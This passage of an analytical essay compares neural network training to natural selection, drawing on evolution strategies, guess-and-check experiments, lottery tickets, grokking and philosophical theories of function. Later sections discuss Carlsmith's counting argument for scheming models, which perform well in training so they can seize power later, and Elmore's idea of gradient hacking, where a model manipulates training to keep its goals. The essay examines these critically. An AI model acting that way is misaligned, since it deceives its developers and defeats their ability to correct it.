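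Evolution strategies can get around this problem in another way, because an altered copy of a model may give answers that its parent almost never gives. The smallest Qwen model in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* began with 0.1% accuracy on Countdown. PPO and GRPO raised it to at most 0.5%, while evolution strategies raised it to 14.4%. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning could not find good enough answers to build on, while changing the parameters created better models to learn from.

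Evolution strategies can also get stuck when all the copies earn the same reward, because there is then no indication of which way to move the parent. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training stalls below a certain number of copies, because almost no pair of copies gives a usable signal. The threshold depends on how finely the reward distinguishes good copies from bad ones.

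### The four tests at two levels

Both methods give different results for the variants and for the model that learns from them:

| | What changes | Aimed at improvement? | Real alternatives lost? | Source of the drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies: copies | Nothing lasting, since each round makes a new group | No | Yes, all of them | Outside: the rewards |
| Evolution strategies: parent | One network | Yes, on average | No | Outside |
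| GRPO: answers | The share of each kind of answer | No | Yes, though the model can produce the same answer again | Outside: the rewards |
| GRPO: parameters | One network | Yes, judging by the sampled answers | No | Outside |

The method resembles natural selection in that the copies vary at random and the computer scores them, but it discards every copy, including the best, and every copy affects the next parent. A copy with a z-score of −2 pushes the parent away as strongly as one with +2 pulls it closer. Natural selection has no equivalent of this push, since a giraffe that starves leaves no offspring and does not move the next generation away from its own traits. Population-based training is closer to natural selection, because whole networks persist side by side and better ones replace worse ones.

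For GRPO, a variational account of the answers is correct, because right answers become a larger share of the model's output while individual wrong answers do not turn into right ones. But answers do not produce further answers. Their shares change because training changes the one network that generates them, so the variational account of the behaviour depends on a transformational account of the model.

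If a reward favours flattery, GRPO can directly strengthen flattery only if some sampled answers are more flattering than others. This doesn't require unflattering models to exist and be eliminated. A habit that never appears in the samples gets no direct reward or penalty, though it may change as a side effect of updates to the shared parameters.

### Selection or noise?

Evolution strategies and GRPO sort variants by the same z-score, so selection alone can't explain the differences between them. Evolution strategies add noise to the parameters and use the scores to average that noise into an update, while GRPO varies the answers and uses backpropagation to turn their scores into a change of parameters.

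The strongest evidence that noise matters is that a formula that ignores the rewards predicts how far the parameters move. The evidence is weaker for forgetting, which the small training sets could also explain. The resistance to reward hacking may also come from noise, since testing copies around the parent penalises solutions that work only at one precise setting. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* gives a broader account, in which noise smooths out the reward, but presents it as a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence.

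The experiment by Dailey and colleagues comes closest to isolating selection. Using only the noise from the best of 30 copies selected more strictly than averaging the noise from all of them, and it worked less well. However, the experiment compared two versions of evolution strategies, so it can't explain why GRPO narrows a model's answers more than evolution strategies do.

*Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) uses a hybrid method that could help show whether parameter variation or the gradient step affects the range of answers. The method takes one answer from each of several altered copies of a model, rewards the answers that agree with the majority, and then updates a single model by gradient. A researcher could run it with the same checking program as GRPO. If the method preserved the range of answers, the benefit would come from varying the parameters during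 sampling. If the range still narrowed, the gradient step would be the more likely cause.

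## Networks drawn at random until one fits the data

Evolution strategies and GRPO score real variants, but they use the scores to change a single network. In *guess and check*, a computer sets every parameter at random and checks whether the resulting network gets all the training examples right. If it doesn't, the computer throws the network away and draws another rather than changing it.

Drawing networks at random until one fits the data is selection in its simplest form. The draws are undirected, the computer builds every network it rejects, and the network it keeps is not changed after it is drawn. The procedure resembles the school in Sober's example that admits only children who can already read and then teaches them nothing.

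Guess and check lets us test whether it matters how a network that fits the data was found. A network with far more parameters than training examples can fit those examples in many ways, and the networks that fit will give different outputs on new examples. Researchers can therefore compare how well networks found by guess and check *generalise*, or perform on new examples, with how well networks trained by gradient descent do.

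If random drawing and gradient descent produce the same mix of networks, we can predict the result of training from which kinds of network are most common among those that fit the data. Describing training as selection would then be a fair guide to the outcome, even though gradient descent works by altering one network. If the mixes differ, we also need to know where training starts and which steps it takes.

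### Early signs of agreement

The usual reason to expect agreement is the *volume hypothesis*, the idea that among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more space than those that don't. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains how the differences in volume can become so large. A region that is twice as wide in every one of N parameters has 2^N times the volume. With 100 parameters, that is a factor of about 10^30.

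In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the two mixes in detail. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images from the standard MNIST collection. They did this a million times from different random starts, and after each run they recorded the network's answers on 100 new images.

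They could not make the comparison by guess and check, because a classifier that answered by flipping coins would label all 10,000 images correctly about once in 10^3010 attempts. Instead they estimated the result of random draws with a *Gaussian process*, a mathematical description of random networks that is exact when the layers are infinitely wide. Their paper's title refers to Bayesian inference because drawing networks at random and discarding those that contradict the data amounts to updating a prior belief on that data.

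SGD's results closely matched those of random draws. SGD got 1.88% of the new images wrong on average, compared with an estimated 1.61% for random draws. A set of 100 yes-or-no questions has about 10^30 possible lists of answers, yet the same few tens of lists made up 90% of the probability under either method. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement on pictures of clothing and on film reviews. They concluded that networks generalise mainly because of how they are built, and that SGD makes only a secondary difference.

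Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) actually drew the networks in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. They used LeNet, an early image-recognition network, and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. To keep the number of draws manageable, they used only two categories of image and between 2 and 32 training examples. In slides titled *Loss landscape is all you need*, they note that this network has over 10,000 parameters and can classify every training image correctly while misclassifying all 10,000 test images. But random draws seldom produced networks that fit the training data but generalised badly. Among networks with similar loss, those drawn at random generalised about as well as those trained with SGD.

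*Neural Redshift* (2024) adds that networks generalise because of their design. Almost any network of the usual design computes a simple function when its weights are random, and simple functions that fit the data tend to generalise. The researchers could not reproduce the result with a design that lacked this bias towards simple functions.

### A poor start for gradient descent

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the comparison had put SGD at a disadvantage. They trained LeNet on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and collected 2,000 networks that fit the images for each method and each way of drawing the starting weights. With weights between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that developers normally use, SGD's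 average rose to 96.3%, while that of guess and check hardly changed.

Large starting weights hinder SGD because they make a network's outputs large. When the score for the right digit exceeds the score for the wrong one by 10, the usual loss for such tasks has a slope of only about 0.00005, so training almost stops as soon as the network gets its last training image right. When the gap is only 1, the slope is about 0.27, and training continues to widen the gap. Large starting weights don't affect guess and check, because multiplying all the weights in one of LeNet's layers by the same positive number doesn't change which digit has the higher score.

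Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks made no training errors, but their loss was still above zero, so SGD could keep adjusting them. SGD improved almost all of them on new images, and they ended up about as good as networks it had trained from ordinary random starts. The well-generalising networks that SGD reaches must therefore be uncommon among networks that fit the training data.

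Wider layers improved SGD but barely changed guess and check, so the benefit of width came from the gradient steps. Extra layers made guess and check worse, and SGD either got worse or stayed the same. However, the experiments used at most a few dozen images, and Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful when data are plentiful.

### Width, depth and the amount of data

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that the answer can be yes or no. The task is to recover a table of numbers from a few measurements of it, using a network whose layers multiply together to form the table. The true table has a simple pattern. In the simplest case, every row is a multiple of the same row.

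As the layers get wider, the entries of a random table become independent of one another. Fitting the measurements then gives no information about the rest of the table, so guess and check, which draws random tables until one fits, does no better than a single blind draw. Earlier work proved that gradient descent from small starting weights still recovers the table, at least in a two-layer version. Adding layers helps guess and check if the rows of the true table are all multiples of one row. A product of many random layers is nearly always close to a table with that pattern, so a random table that fits the measurements is probably close to correct.

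The result about width is compatible with that of Mingard and colleagues, whose infinitely wide networks generalised well, because the data were different. A wide random network gives similar outputs for similar images, so fitting it to one handwritten 7 affects its output for another. In the table task, the hidden parts do not resemble the measured ones in this way.

The amount of data matters too. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that the studies favouring gradient descent had used very few examples, while some of those favouring the volume hypothesis had used many. To cover the range in between, they trained networks to sort images into ten categories. Their basic network had 75,958 weights, each either +1 or −1. Waiting for a random draw to fit 600 images would have taken too long, so they used a method from physics that flips a few weights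 at a time and estimates how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. One of these estimates took 645 hours.

The table gives the most common test accuracy among all networks that fit the training images, next to the average for gradient descent on the full training set.

| Training images | Digits: random | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: random | Clothing: gradient descent |
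|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as data grow. The gap in percentage points does shrink, but most of the change happens between 30 and 300 images. From 300 to 600, the gap to SGD widened slightly in three of their six comparisons. The ratio of errors rose on digits, where random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, it fell from 1.7 to 1.4. We can't extrapolate from 600 images to the amount of data that commercial models use, and networks with only two possible values per weight may behave differently from ordinary ones.

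Theory gives some reason to expect random networks to do well with enough data. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) consider large networks of width W and depth D when a smaller network of width w and depth d could also explain the data. They prove that if we draw one of the large networks at random from all those that fit n examples, its error rate is at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. If w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, then wdWD is 300,000, whereas the large network has about ten million parameters.

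A small network fits inside a large one in very many ways. If the spare units barely affect the output, many of their weights can vary without changing what the network does. Simple explanations therefore fill far more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones. This bound doesn't conflict with the theorem about tables, because it also gets worse as W grows. Alexander and colleagues hold the number of measurements fixed while the width increases.

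*Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) tests a related theory on 1,000 random draws for each of three simple networks, and finds test losses consistent with the theory's prediction. The researchers avoided SGD because it might favour some fitting networks over others. Theorems about random draws therefore don't automatically apply to SGD.

### The odds of drawing a language model

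Nobody could run guess and check from scratch for a language model. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the chance that random starting weights would already behave almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a trained model with 31 million parameters. The estimate is about one in 10^360,000,000. It covers only that model's behaviour, and the chance of drawing some equally good model could be much higher.

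Scherlis and Belrose think it "likely false" that training literally samples networks as Bayesian inference would. They favour the weaker claim that the chance of training ending in a given low-loss region is roughly proportional to the region's volume. As evidence, they trained an image classifier to fit its training data but do badly on a separate set of images. This classifier occupied a smaller volume than one trained normally.

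Random guessing becomes practical once a model has been trained. *Neural Thickets* describes a method that makes thousands of copies of a trained language model, adds random noise to each, keeps the best 50 and lets them vote on each answer. With models of up to 8 billion parameters, this mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies for the same amount of training computation. The comparison favors guessing, since PPO and GRPO often gave only one answer per question, and some of the improvement came from better formatting. Still, this stage involved no gradient steps. Good solutions are so rare near an untrained network that a search has to proceed in steps, which gradient descent has already taken for a trained model.

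The evidence supports describing training as selection only in a limited sense. The networks that are common among those that fit the data give a good first prediction of what training produces, particularly when there is plenty of data. However, training is also *path-dependent*, meaning its result depends on where it starts and how it proceeds. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, the scale of the starting weights alone made a large difference.

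### Counting the goals that fit

The same question arises in an argument about *scheming*. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. He put the chance of substantial scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans and understands its own situation.

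One of his reasons is the *counting argument*:

1. A model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to perform well in training.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because performing well now helps it gain the power to pursue that goal later.
3. So there are more possible schemers than non-schemers that perform well in training.
4. Other things being equal, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer.

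For example, a model that wanted to fill the world with libraries and one that wanted to cover it in forest might both behave perfectly until nobody could stop them. Carlsmith relied more on a looser version of the argument, which is only that there are many ways to be a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have some reason to think training avoids it.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, objected that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise, because a network can do badly on new examples in far more ways than it can do well. In the experiment by Mingard and colleagues, only one of the 10^30 possible lists of answers is completely right, and more than half contain between 47 and 53 errors. If every list were equally likely, we would expect about 50 errors in 100, but SGD averaged fewer than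 two.

Defenders of the argument made three main replies. One was that Belrose and Pope should have counted parameter settings rather than functions, since many settings can compute the same function. By that count, the networks that generalise may well be in the majority. This is the volume hypothesis again. It preserves the general idea of counting but removes the support for step 4, because we can't tell from a long list of possible goals how much volume each one has.

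We also can't settle the matter by showing that each schemer's region is small. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* points out that small regions can still matter if there are many of them. We would need to multiply the number of scheming goals by the typical volume of their regions, then compare the result with the same product for other goals. Madhow and Wang's theorem suggests that goals a small network can represent would have an advantage, but we can't infer from it whether those are schemers' goals.

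Another reply was that developers worked hard to stop networks from memorising their training data, and have not yet found comparable techniques against scheming. This is partly right, because the choice of network design matters so much. But LeNet reached 82.8% accuracy on new images through guess and check, without any of the usual training techniques. So neural networks don't succeed just because developers patched a problem they had noticed.

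Carlsmith himself replied that counting arguments ignore the path training takes, but that his report also contains arguments that take it into account. One of these, about small steps, doesn't require training to resemble a random draw.

### Where the draw enters

The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of a counting argument, which starts from the premise that "we are drawing from a space" containing many more of one thing than another. Carlsmith's version assumes this draw between steps 3 and 4. The first three steps concern which models could exist, and they support a conclusion about which model will exist only if training works like a draw from those possibilities, with roughly equal chances for each.

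The word "selection" makes this step easy to miss. *Scheming AIs* refers to the "selection pressure being applied to the goal that training selects". But selection favours variants that perform better, and the argument assumes that all these goals lead to equally good performance in training. Pressure to perform well therefore can't determine which one training produces. That must depend on something else, such as the volume each goal occupies, the starting point or the order of the steps.

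In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the reasoning to a creationist argument that working proteins are too rare among all possible ones for nature to have found them by chance. Evolution doesn't draw whole proteins at random, so their rarity doesn't show that it couldn't have found them. The comparison is fair up to a point, but treating a process as a random draw isn't always a mistake. Mingard and colleagues predicted the results of SGD quite accurately that way, because they weighted each function by its probability under random parameters instead of counting every function equally.

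In training, the probability of a function depends on the size of what Mingard and colleagues call its *basin of attraction*, the set of starting parameters from which training reaches it. Suppose 1,000 goals would all produce perfect training behaviour, and 990 of them belong to schemers. If training were equally likely to reach each goal, it would produce a schemer 99% of the time. If it instead reached each schemer's goal from only 0.01% of starting points, it would produce a schemer in 9.9% of runs and reach one of the other ten goals in the remaining 90.1%. The number of goals alone therefore doesn't determine the odds, though these figures are invented and others would favour schemers.

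### Scheming in small steps

If we count only networks that training can reach by small improving steps, anyone making the argument has to explain how a model could gradually become a schemer. A schemer needs a long-term goal, an understanding that it is in training, and a plan that connects the two. If each part helped only when the others were present, gradient descent would be unlikely to build any of them. The chain of two multiplications was stuck at a = b = 0 for the same reason.

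The parts could also develop for other reasons. Long-term planning is useful for long tasks, and a model may learn how AI training works from the text it learns to predict. By the time developers train it on real-world tasks, it might need only a small change in its goals to become a schemer.

Carlsmith's argument about small steps starts from a model whose goals are not quite what its training rewards. Training could improve its performance by correcting those goals, or by making the model care about the long term, so that it would perform well for strategic reasons. If the second change is smaller, gradient descent may make it first. The number of scheming goals matters again here, since the more there are, the more likely it is that one lies nearby. But only the goals near a particular model at a particular stage of training count here.

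The order of events matters too. If a model already has goals that lead it to perform as well as possible before it understands its situation, becoming a schemer would not lower the loss, so the gradient would not push it toward scheming. If it becomes a schemer first and performs equally well, the gradient would not push it toward other goals, so scheming would persist unless it hurt performance, for example because the model spent effort on planning that the task didn't need.

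Volume estimates might eventually replace some of this speculation. Scherlis and Belrose propose measuring the volume of starting points that lead to a given behaviour after training, which would give almost exactly the probability that SGD produces that behaviour. Such a measurement for scheming would replace the equal chances assumed in step 4.

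## Parts that compete inside a single network

A network trained by gradient descent doesn't compete with other networks, but its parts may compete with each other. A *circuit* is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation, such as detecting an edge in an image. Perhaps many circuits exist when training starts, and training strengthens the useful ones while the others fade. A variational account would then be true of the circuits, even though a transformational one is true of the network. One commenter on Douglas's post described training this way, and another thought the description was false.

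### Lottery tickets

The best-known evidence comes from *pruning*, the deletion of weights from a trained network. Engineers knew that they could often delete more than 90% of the weights without losing accuracy. They also knew that if they trained such a sparse network from scratch, it usually did worse. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found a way around this:

1. Draw the starting weights at random and record them.
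2. Train the network.
3. Delete the smallest weights.
4. Return every surviving weight to its recorded starting value.
5. Train the smaller network, and repeat from step 3 to delete more.

Frankle and Carbin tried this on a network with 266,000 weights that recognised handwritten digits. With 21% of the weights left, the network reached its lowest loss on held-out images 38% sooner than the full network. With only 3.6% left, it still did about as well as the full one. The starting weights mattered, because when they kept the same 21% of connections but drew new starting weights, training took 2.5 times as long and accuracy was half a percentage point lower. They called the small network a *winning ticket*, as in a lottery, because its random starting weights happened to train well.

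Frankle and Carbin showed that a large network contains a small one, which they call a winning ticket, that trains well by itself. They "conjecture (but do not empirically show)" that SGD seeks out such a subnetwork in ordinary training. They also found that the weights in winning tickets moved further during training than other weights did, so the tickets weren't nearly finished at the start, although the name suggests that they already work and that training only has to pick them out. In deeper networks, they found winning tickets only when training began with a low learning rate. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, report that researchers still lack an agreed experimental setup.

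*Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a LessWrong post, rejects the stronger reading. It argues that a random network is very unlikely to contain a neuron that reliably responds to dogs, though it may well contain simple edge detectors. A commenter objected that researchers had reached 65% accuracy on a standard image test just by choosing which weights to delete from an untrained network. The post's author replied that choosing what to delete is a kind of training.

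A small example shows that the reply is right. Suppose a network has two paths from an input x to the output, one contributing x and the other −x. The network outputs zero for every input. If we delete the second path, the network outputs x, but it was not computing x before. Pruning can therefore show that a network contained the parts of a circuit without showing that the circuit was already operating.

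Because large networks often change little during training, the post instead treats the tickets as all the functions a network could compute after small changes to its weights. SGD then discards the functions that don't fit the data and in effect picks one of the rest at random. But most of these tickets are networks that nobody builds, like the steps gradient descent could have taken but didn't, so they can't be the missing population. A commenter points out that models of this kind can't explain how networks learn new features, because in them what each neuron computes doesn't change during training.

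### From memorising to adding

Better evidence of competition comes from *grokking*, in which a network learns its training examples quickly but starts to generalise only much later. The usual task is modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 100 + 20 = 7. A network trained on some of the 12,769 possible sums soon gets all of those right but does badly on the rest. After much more training, it gets the rest right too.

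Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute this to two circuits, one that memorises the answer to each training sum and one that adds. Either could answer every training sum correctly. The memorising circuit forms faster, but the adding circuit is more *efficient*, meaning that it gives equally confident answers with smaller weights. Weight decay in effect adds a penalty to the loss, proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Once both circuits exist, training can therefore lower the loss by strengthening the adding circuit and weakening the memorising one, even though the network already answers every training sum correctly.

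The worse circuit doesn't have to disappear. Suppose the memorising circuit needs weights whose squares sum to 400 to supply the whole output, and the general circuit needs 100. In a one-layer network, output is proportional to the weights, so a circuit that supplies half the output needs only a quarter of its sum of squares. The combination with the smallest total gets 80% of the output from the general circuit and 20% from the memorising one. Its total is 0.8² × 100 + 0.2² × 400 = 80, which is less than the 100 the general circuit needs alone. In a two-layer network, a circuit that supplies half the output needs half its sum of squares. The same split would total 160, so the total is smallest when the general circuit supplies all the output. Varma and colleagues prove that both outcomes are possible in a model of this kind.

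Their theory also predicts that memorising will be more efficient than the general circuit when the training set is below some critical size. A memorising circuit has to store every additional sum, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while the general circuit's efficiency stays the same. Varma and colleagues tested this by taking small transformers that had learned to answer every sum and training them further on a subset of the same sums. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other sums fell to nearly zero, a reversal they called "ungrokking". The subset size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of the weight decay.

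They also trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, slightly above their estimate of the critical number. At least six settled at middling accuracy on new sums, as we would expect if both circuits remained. One of these reached 83%.

This is good evidence that the balance between circuits depends on how large their weights need to be, though the explanation is incomplete, because grokking sometimes happens without weight decay. But gradient descent built both circuits and then changed their relative strengths, rather than selecting from variants that existed before training. A circuit that stores the answers to particular sums can't exist before the network has trained on them, and the general circuit also developed during training.

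### Strengthened or built?

Some circuits have precursors in the random starting weights. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, studied networks that do modular addition by arranging the numbers in circles, as on a clock face. The circles differ in how far round each number is from the one before. With a modulus of 59, all 29 possible circles are faintly present in the random values that initially represent the numbers, but only three to five usually survive training.

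Ding and colleagues drew ten sets of starting values and trained 50 networks from each, varying the rest of the network. Circles that were stronger at the start survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85. When they artificially made one circle much stronger than the rest, it nearly always survived. A simple classifier that used each circle's initial strength and early growth predicted whether it would survive with 84% accuracy. Networks that represented each number with a longer list of values kept more circles. Without weight decay, every circle survived and the networks failed to generalise.

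This case resembles selection among parts more closely than the others here. The circles differ at random before training, and most of them vanish. But they depend on one another. A network restricted to one circle could not do the task, and a network with two still had a high loss, but three circles were enough to bring the loss close to zero.

A circle also needs very little to be "present" at the start. We can break any list of numbers into waves of different frequencies, as we can break a sound into pure tones, so every random table contains every circle. Training still has to build the layers that use the circles to compute answers. The circles' starting strengths don't fully determine which ones survive, either. When Ding and colleagues reduced all but two circles to almost nothing, training sometimes revived one of the others.

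In other cases, rival circuits share parts. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer to label handwritten characters. Each example showed two characters with their labels, followed by a third character of the same kind as one of them. The network could copy the matching character's label, or it could recall the right label from earlier training and find it among the two shown. To see which strategy dominated, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels so the strategies gave different answers. Copying dominated early in training and recall later.

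Copying disappeared as the components of the first layer changed roles, not because its circuit died out. At first these components passed information from each character to the label after it, and later they made each position attend mainly to itself. The second layer hardly changed during the switch. When Singh and colleagues substituted its final version at earlier stages of training, the network behaved almost as before, except at the very beginning. The two strategies fit a variational account because their influence on the output rose and fell, but the components that carried them out changed individually, as a transformational account describes.

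The strategies also helped each other. On data that only copying could solve, the network learned very slowly. It learned quickly when Singh and colleagues gave it the second layer of a network that had ended up using recall. But if recall was fully formed first, copying never appeared. Copying therefore arose partly because it could use machinery that was also developing for recall, which later replaced it.

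| Parts | Present at the start? | What happened to the losers |
|---|---|---|
| Winning tickets | The starting weights were, but not a working circuit | The researchers deleted the other weights |
| Memorising and general circuits | No | The weaker circuit shrank, sometimes only partly |
| Circles for addition | Faintly | Most shrank to almost nothing |
| Copying and recall | No | Training converted some parts of the copying circuit and reused others |

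The commenter who spoke of selection pressure on existing circuits was therefore partly right about the circles, but that description doesn't fit the other cases well.

### What makes a part "for" something

Researchers who find a circuit often say what it is for. In biology, the *selected effects theory* makes such statements precise by defining a trait's function as the effect for which selection favoured it. Zebra stripes are for deterring biting flies if striped zebras left more offspring because their stripes deterred flies. The theory is attractive because it separates functions from lucky accidents, such as a nose's ability to hold up glasses, and because a trait's function helps explain why the trait exists. It also allows for malfunction, since a broken arm still has the history that gave it its function.

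The philosopher Justin Garson thinks the traditional theory is too narrow, because it gives functions only to things that reproduce. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2016), he proposes that an effect is also a part's function if it helped the part to be retained over others in a population. His main example is the synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. If a kitten has one eye covered from birth, most cells in its visual cortex come to respond only to the open eye. If both eyes are covered, the cells go on responding to both, so disuse alone can't explain the change. Synapses that carry signals from the open eye must be driving out the others. Garson concludes that the function of the surviving synapses is to carry visual information, since that is why the brain retained them.

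Garson doesn't think all learning creates functions. Under Hebb's rule, a connection strengthens when one neuron often activates another. If no other connection loses out, nothing has been selected, and on his view the stronger connection gains no new function. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, distinguishes neural selection from "neural construction". This resembles the distinction between circuits that training favours over others and circuits that it simply builds.

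### Do rocks have functions?

In the standard objection to Garson's theory, waves wear away the soft rocks on a beach, and the hard ones remain because they are hard. The theory seems to imply that hardness has the function of resisting erosion, and that a hard rock that crumbles has malfunctioned.

Garson answered that the rocks are not a population, because one rock's erosion doesn't affect the others. Neander then suggested a pile of rocks that grind against each other. Garson replied that in a population each member affects many of the others, but in a pyramid of ten rocks only 18 of the 45 possible pairs touch.

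Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, notes that in a pile of three rocks, every rock can touch both of the others. The philosopher Brandon Conley had raised a similar problem with rocks in a shaking container. Another philosopher, Peter Schulte, tried to fix Garson's theory by requiring members of a population to compete, so that one harms another's prospects by improving its own. Roloff objects that predators and their prey would then form a single population. A neuron would also compete with the neurons of rival animals, because the food that keeps one animal's neurons alive is no longer available to the others. Garson's theory therefore needs a way to identify the group in which selection took place.

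Roloff further objects that selection can spread one trait separately from others when organisms reproduce, whereas a thing that is merely retained keeps all its properties. Retention therefore explains why that individual still exists, but not why it has one trait rather than another. Roloff concludes that functions based on retention are at best a marginal case.

Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, adopts a stricter definition, which requires members of a population to be of the same type and to affect one another's prospects by using a common resource. Rocks in a shaker don't use up anything that other rocks need, so they have no functions. Garson was answering Conley, Schulte and another critic rather than Roloff, but the same-type requirement also prevents predators and prey from forming a single population. The definition is less effective at excluding neurons in rival animals,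 which are of the same type and depend on the same limited food.

Roloff prefers an idea from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. Natural selection probably gave the brain a mechanism whose function is to strengthen connections that lead to successful behaviour. Each connection the mechanism strengthens then inherits a *derived* function from it, whether or not that connection outcompeted others. Garson accepts that derived functions exist, but considers this a needlessly convoluted way to explain new functions in the brain.

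### Functions for trained circuits

The circles in Ding and colleagues' networks meet Garson's stricter definition quite well. They are of the same type and share limited resources. Weight decay penalizes large weights, and once a few circles produce the right answers, little gradient remains to strengthen the others. We can therefore say, under Garson's theory, that a surviving circle is for adding. Without weight decay, however, every circle survives, so none was retained over the others.

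Circuits that training builds without rivals are harder for Garson's theory to explain. In the example with two parameters, w1 moved towards 3 because that lowered the loss. As with Hebb's rule, there was no competition, so the theory would give w1 no function. Yet the three features that make the theory attractive are all present here. Lowering the loss explains why w1 has its value, we can distinguish this effect from any accidental effects of w1, and the network would malfunction if someone corrupted the file.

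Garson's own argument therefore seems to count against him. He calls it arbitrary to require reproduction, because retention has the same attractions without it. By the same reasoning, it looks arbitrary to require rivals when change is directed.

Garson requires selection because otherwise anything that perpetuates itself might have a function. He recalls the philosopher Christopher Boorse's example of a hose that leaks a gas, which knocks out any scientist who tries to fix it. The leak persists because of this effect, but knocking out scientists isn't its function. Gradient descent adjusts a part in the direction that lowers the loss, rather than just letting it persist. Nothing adjusts the leak or the rocks in this way, so we can drop the requirement of rivals here without giving functions to either.

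Millikan's approach gives the same result more directly. Developers use gradient descent to lower the loss, and the circuits it produces inherit the function of lowering the loss, whether training built or strengthened them. This makes a circuit's function depend on human purposes, which Garson wants to avoid for biological functions. That dependence seems much less troubling for a network, because a network is an artefact.

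On either view, we can say that a circuit is for some effect only if the effect helps explain why training produced or kept the circuit. Being useful now isn't enough. In grokking, the correct answers to unseen sums had no influence on training. The general circuit grew because it answered the training sums with smaller weights. Strictly speaking, its success on new sums is a by-product, although it answers both kinds of sum by adding. In larger models, what a circuit seems to be for could differ from the effect that made it grow. For example, a circuit that seems to be for honesty may have grown because it produced answers that human raters liked.

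Ungrokking suggests a way to test such claims. Researchers could change the data so that the circuit's supposed effect no longer lowers the loss, continue training with weight decay, and see whether the circuit fades. If it doesn't, something other than that effect may be maintaining it.

### Genes that spread at their bearer's expense

If circuits compete, perhaps one could prosper by harming the network, as some genes do by harming the animals that carry them. Normally, each of an animal's two variants of a gene reaches half of its eggs or sperm. In mice, a cluster of genes called the t haplotype reaches more than half because it kills sperm that lack it. Suppose a mouse would normally have ten offspring and pass a given variant to five of them. A variant that cuts the number of offspring to seven but reaches 90% of them gets into 6.3 on average, so it spreads even though its carriers have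 fewer offspring.

Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, compares such genes with a possible kind of *gradient hacking*, in which part of a model protects itself from training or steers the updates. She speculates that some circuits might resist being rewritten, either because training doesn't reach them or because disturbing them would increase the loss.

The comparison fails because genes and circuits gain influence in different ways. A cheating gene can spread through sabotage even as its bearer's success falls, because the gene's success depends on how many copies of it reach the next generation. In ordinary training, the slope of one shared loss determines how every parameter moves. If a circuit sabotages a useful neighbour, that slope already includes the resulting rise in the loss, so the sabotage by itself makes gradient descent weaken the circuit.

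Selfish parts can appear when a system scores its parts separately. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983, gave each of its problem-solving rules a score called "Worth". One rule got a very high score by listing itself as the discoverer of other rules. A network could contain a similar conflict if its developer trained different parts on different losses.

A harmful circuit can persist even when every part of the network shares the same loss. Plain gradient descent doesn't change a circuit that has no effect on the training loss. A circuit can also persist because other parts have come to depend on it, so that weakening it would raise the loss at first, even if the network could eventually do better without it. Both fit Elmore's suggestion that circuits might resist change, but neither lets a circuit spread while harming the network, the way the t haplotype spreads among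 mice.

Elmore calls recombination, the reshuffling of genes between generations, the major "genetic alignment technology". A gene may be combined with different genes in the next generation, so it usually spreads best by helping to build a successful organism. She notes that gradient descent has no direct counterpart to recombination. A counterpart is less necessary when there is a single loss, because the network's parts have no separate reproductive success.

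She also describes a kind of gradient hacking in which a whole model has its own goals and manipulates its performance so that training preserves them. A shared loss does not protect against this, because the conflict is between the model and its developers rather than among the model's parts.

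## The argument from human evolution to trained AI

Even if all the parts of a network work together to lower the loss, the network as a whole might pursue aims that its developers never intended. The best-known argument that training could produce such aims starts from human evolution. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argue roughly as follows:

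1. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes.
2. Humans came to want other things, such as friendship, sex and sweet food, which usually went with reproduction at the time.
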